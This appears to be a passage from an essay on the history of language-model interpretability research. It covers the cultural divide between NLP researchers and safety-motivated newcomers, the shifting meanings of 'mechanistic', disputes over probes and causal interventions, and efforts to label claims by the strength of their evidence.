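Culture divided the two groups more than methods did. Many newcomers came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning, often because they believed that language models might threaten human survival and that understanding them could reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared their work on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in chat groups and at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publishing because they feared it would speed up dangerous AI capabilities. Many NLP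 researchers did not know that this community existed, and the newcomers may have assumed that NLP researchers were absent from the forums because they were not interested.

When the newcomers began submitting papers to academic conferences, NLP researchers complained that the papers repeated old work. In 2023 Belinkov called a paper on reading and controlling models' internal representations important, but added that it "fails to engage with a large body of work" from the previous five years. Jacob Andreas of MIT joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again".

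The complaint had some merit. Nanda's guide to the field credited activation patching to Meng and colleagues' 2022 paper on editing facts in language models, although Vig and colleagues and Geiger and colleagues had both used it in 2020. Popular guides often began their reading lists with work from 2021 or 2022, so a newcomer could follow one and never learn about the earlier debates over probes and attention.

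Saphra and Wiegreffe both come from the NLP side, and Wiegreffe co-wrote one of the main papers in the attention dispute, so they are not neutral observers. Much of their evidence about the quarrel comes from social media posts, which may exaggerate it. They also assign researchers to a community by background and professional network, so their categories cannot show whether the two groups' methods differed. But they readily credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

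### Four meanings of "mechanistic"

As the communities mixed, the word "mechanistic" acquired several meanings. Saphra and Wiegreffe distinguish four:

- In the narrow technical sense, mechanistic research finds the causal mechanisms inside a network that turn its input into its output.
- In the broad technical sense, it is any research that examines a network's internals.
- In the narrow cultural sense, it is whatever the community that grew up around Olah's program and AI safety produces.
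- In the broad cultural sense, it is all interpretability research, especially on language models.

A linguist who trains a probe to find plural subjects in BERT is doing mechanistic research under the broad technical and broad cultural definitions, but not under the narrow ones. Vig and colleagues' mediation analysis of gender bias meets the narrow technical definition because they intervened on neurons and attention heads. It does not meet the narrow cultural definition because they worked outside the newer community.

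Some causal researchers want a stricter technical definition that requires a complete causal path from input to output. This would exclude one of the newcomers' best-known findings, induction heads, which help a model continue "ABABA" with "B" by attending to what followed "A" earlier. The explanation of induction heads covers only one step and leaves out how the model recognizes the repeating pattern.

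NLP researchers had practical reasons to call their work mechanistic interpretability. Students were asking for supervisors in the field, and charities concerned with AI risk were funding it. Andreas remarked in 2024 that the difference between mechanistic and other interpretability seemed to lie mainly in the authors' social network. The remark describes how many people had come to use the word "mechanistic", though it is too dismissive of the original technical meaning.

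### The newcomers' account

Olah says he was breaking with saliency maps, and that this had little to do with linguistics. He recalls a senior colleague at Google Brain telling him, shortly before he left, that "all interpretability is bullshit". He wanted a name that would persuade such skeptics to take a second look, and chose "mechanistic interpretability". He says he aimed to understand how a network's weights correspond to algorithms, and he accepts that the term now covers other work too.

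Olah's colleagues at Anthropic compared the work to reconstructing readable source code from a compiled program. Nanda used the same idea in his 2022 guide, *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer*, defining the field as the study of how to reverse engineer neural networks. But when he compared it with other interpretability research, he relied more on "culture" and "research taste" than on a definition.

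Nanda wrote the guide because the field's terms were scattered across papers not meant as introductions. Bereska and Gavves made a similar complaint in their review *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), noting that the most accessible introductions were still blog posts and lists. Nanda's career is an example of how people entered the field without passing through NLP. According to his 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, he graduated from Cambridge, did several research internships, worked with Olah at Anthropic, and then began independent research while writing materials to help others start.

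The newcomers' work on induction heads explained how pairs of attention heads work together, whereas NLP researchers had mostly described heads one at a time. The newcomers also aimed to recover whole algorithms from weights, which few probing researchers had tried.

That ambition has weakened in parts of the community, as Nanda acknowledged in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk he gave the day after his team published its change of direction. A team that compares probes, prompts and sparse autoencoders on a task has moved closer to ordinary machine learning research and further from the goal that first distinguished the newcomers.

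### Criticism between academic labs

University labs began criticizing one another's evidence before the newcomers arrived. The dispute over probes moved from Zhang and Bowman at New York University to Hewitt and Liang at Stanford, and then to Pimentel, Cotterell and their colleagues, whose group included members at Cambridge and ETH Zurich. Belinkov, Ravichander and Hovy pursued the separate question of whether networks use the information that probes find. In 2025, Agarwal, Manning and colleagues at Stanford evaluated probes against BLiMP, a benchmark that New York University researchers had built.

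The argument over interventions followed a similar course. The Stanford group behind causal abstraction had criticized probes for showing only correlation. Sutter, Pimentel and colleagues, several of them at ETH Zurich, then objected that the group's alignment maps could be too powerful, a complaint earlier made about probes. Méloux and colleagues in Grenoble objected that too many explanations pass causal tests. Stanford researchers and Belinkov's group also drew different conclusions from the poor steering results of sparse autoencoders.

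Researchers trained in neuroscience or psychology usually criticized the stimuli or the unit of analysis. Leavitt and Morcos, who trained as neuroscientists, questioned the single neuron as a unit. Bowers and fellow psychologists objected to uncontrolled images. Linguists, who build minimal pairs, would sympathize with Bowers, but his demand for controlled images conflicts with Cao and Yamins's preference for difficult natural tasks.

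In most of these exchanges, the critics accepted the other lab's measurements but rejected its conclusion. The critics' changing ideas about what counts as evidence explain these disputes better than rivalry between institutions does, because several critics were questioning methods that they or their colleagues had developed. Manning tested his own probe, Belinkov reviewed a method he had used, and Geiger co-wrote the published version of a paper on how interventions like his own can mislead.

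### Shared tests and venues

Some researchers have tried to combine the standards in a single test. In 2024, Arora, Jurafsky and Potts at Stanford adapted sentences from SyntaxGym, a collection made for behavioral tests of grammar, to build *CausalGym*, a benchmark for interpretability methods. Each method, including linear probes and distributed alignment search (DAS), produces a direction in a model's activations. Its score depends on how much an intervention along that direction changes the model's preference between two words. For example, a good direction for grammatical number would let a researcher turn the model's preference for "open" into one for "opens".

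CausalGym takes its sentences from psycholinguistics, some of its methods from probing, and its criterion for success from causal inference. DAS did best, but it had an advantage because it learns its direction from the effects of interventions, which is close to what the benchmark measures. Arora and colleagues therefore added control tasks to check how far a method could impose a pattern that the model had not learned.

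The communities have also begun to meet. Belinkov publicly invited mechanistic researchers to submit to ACL venues, and BlackboxNLP included a panel with some of them in 2023. Nanda and Geiger were both among the organizers of a 2024 workshop on mechanistic interpretability at a major machine learning conference. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025), published in an academic journal, had co-authors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Harvard and MIT. But Saphra and Wiegreffe noted in 2024 that newcomers who submitted to general machine learning conferences still tended to avoid the specialized NLP venues.

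### Labeling claims by their evidence

Meeting at the same workshops does not help much if researchers use the same words differently. Joshi and colleagues propose that researchers label every claim with the rung of Pearl's ladder that their evidence reaches and the rung the claim requires. If the claim requires a higher rung, they should run a stronger experiment or weaken the wording. Their checklist also covers the exact quantity measured and how far the result applies. One of their examples is a finding about English subject-verb agreement in GPT-2 small, which does not automatically extend to other languages or larger models.

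One study examined 186 claims from 50 papers to measure how often their wording went beyond the evidence. A language model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated each claim under written rules and human oversight. Probing counted as observational evidence and activation patching as interventional. "Correlates with" marked an observational claim and "mediates" an interventional one, while "encodes", "computes" and "the circuit" marked claims on the highest rung of the causal ladder. Under these rules, 53.5% of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. The average rate was 64% in papers that searched for circuits and 35% in applied papers. The rate was about the same in abstracts as elsewhere, so a lack of space does not explain the stronger wording.

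These percentages depend heavily on how one reads conventional phrases such as "the circuit", which may mean only "the circuit we found". When Joshi and colleagues excused claims whose only fault was a definite article or a conventional verb, the rate fell to 47.0%. They also gave the same claims to seven language models with fixed instructions, and the models' rates ranged from 34.4% to 65.6%. Joshi and colleagues warn against treating the results as evidence that the papers' findings are wrong.

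The labels are hard to apply, even for the people who wrote the rules. The instructions for raters place "encodes" on the highest rung, while the checklist for authors treats "X encodes Y" as a claim about association. The instructions count interchange interventions as interventional evidence, while the checklist counts them as counterfactual evidence.

The confusion over "encodes" reflects the different traditions. An NLP researcher who writes that a layer encodes the subject's grammatical number may mean that a probe can recover it. A reader trained in causal inference may expect the model's verb to change when someone alters the layer, and a neuroscientist may take the sentence to mean that the subject's number predicts the layer's activity. Labels will not remove this ambiguity until people agree on what each one covers, but the checklist's request for the exact quantity is easier to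 meet now. A researcher who reports a probe's accuracy on plural subjects at layer 8 has told all three readers what was measured, whichever verb the researcher uses to describe the result.
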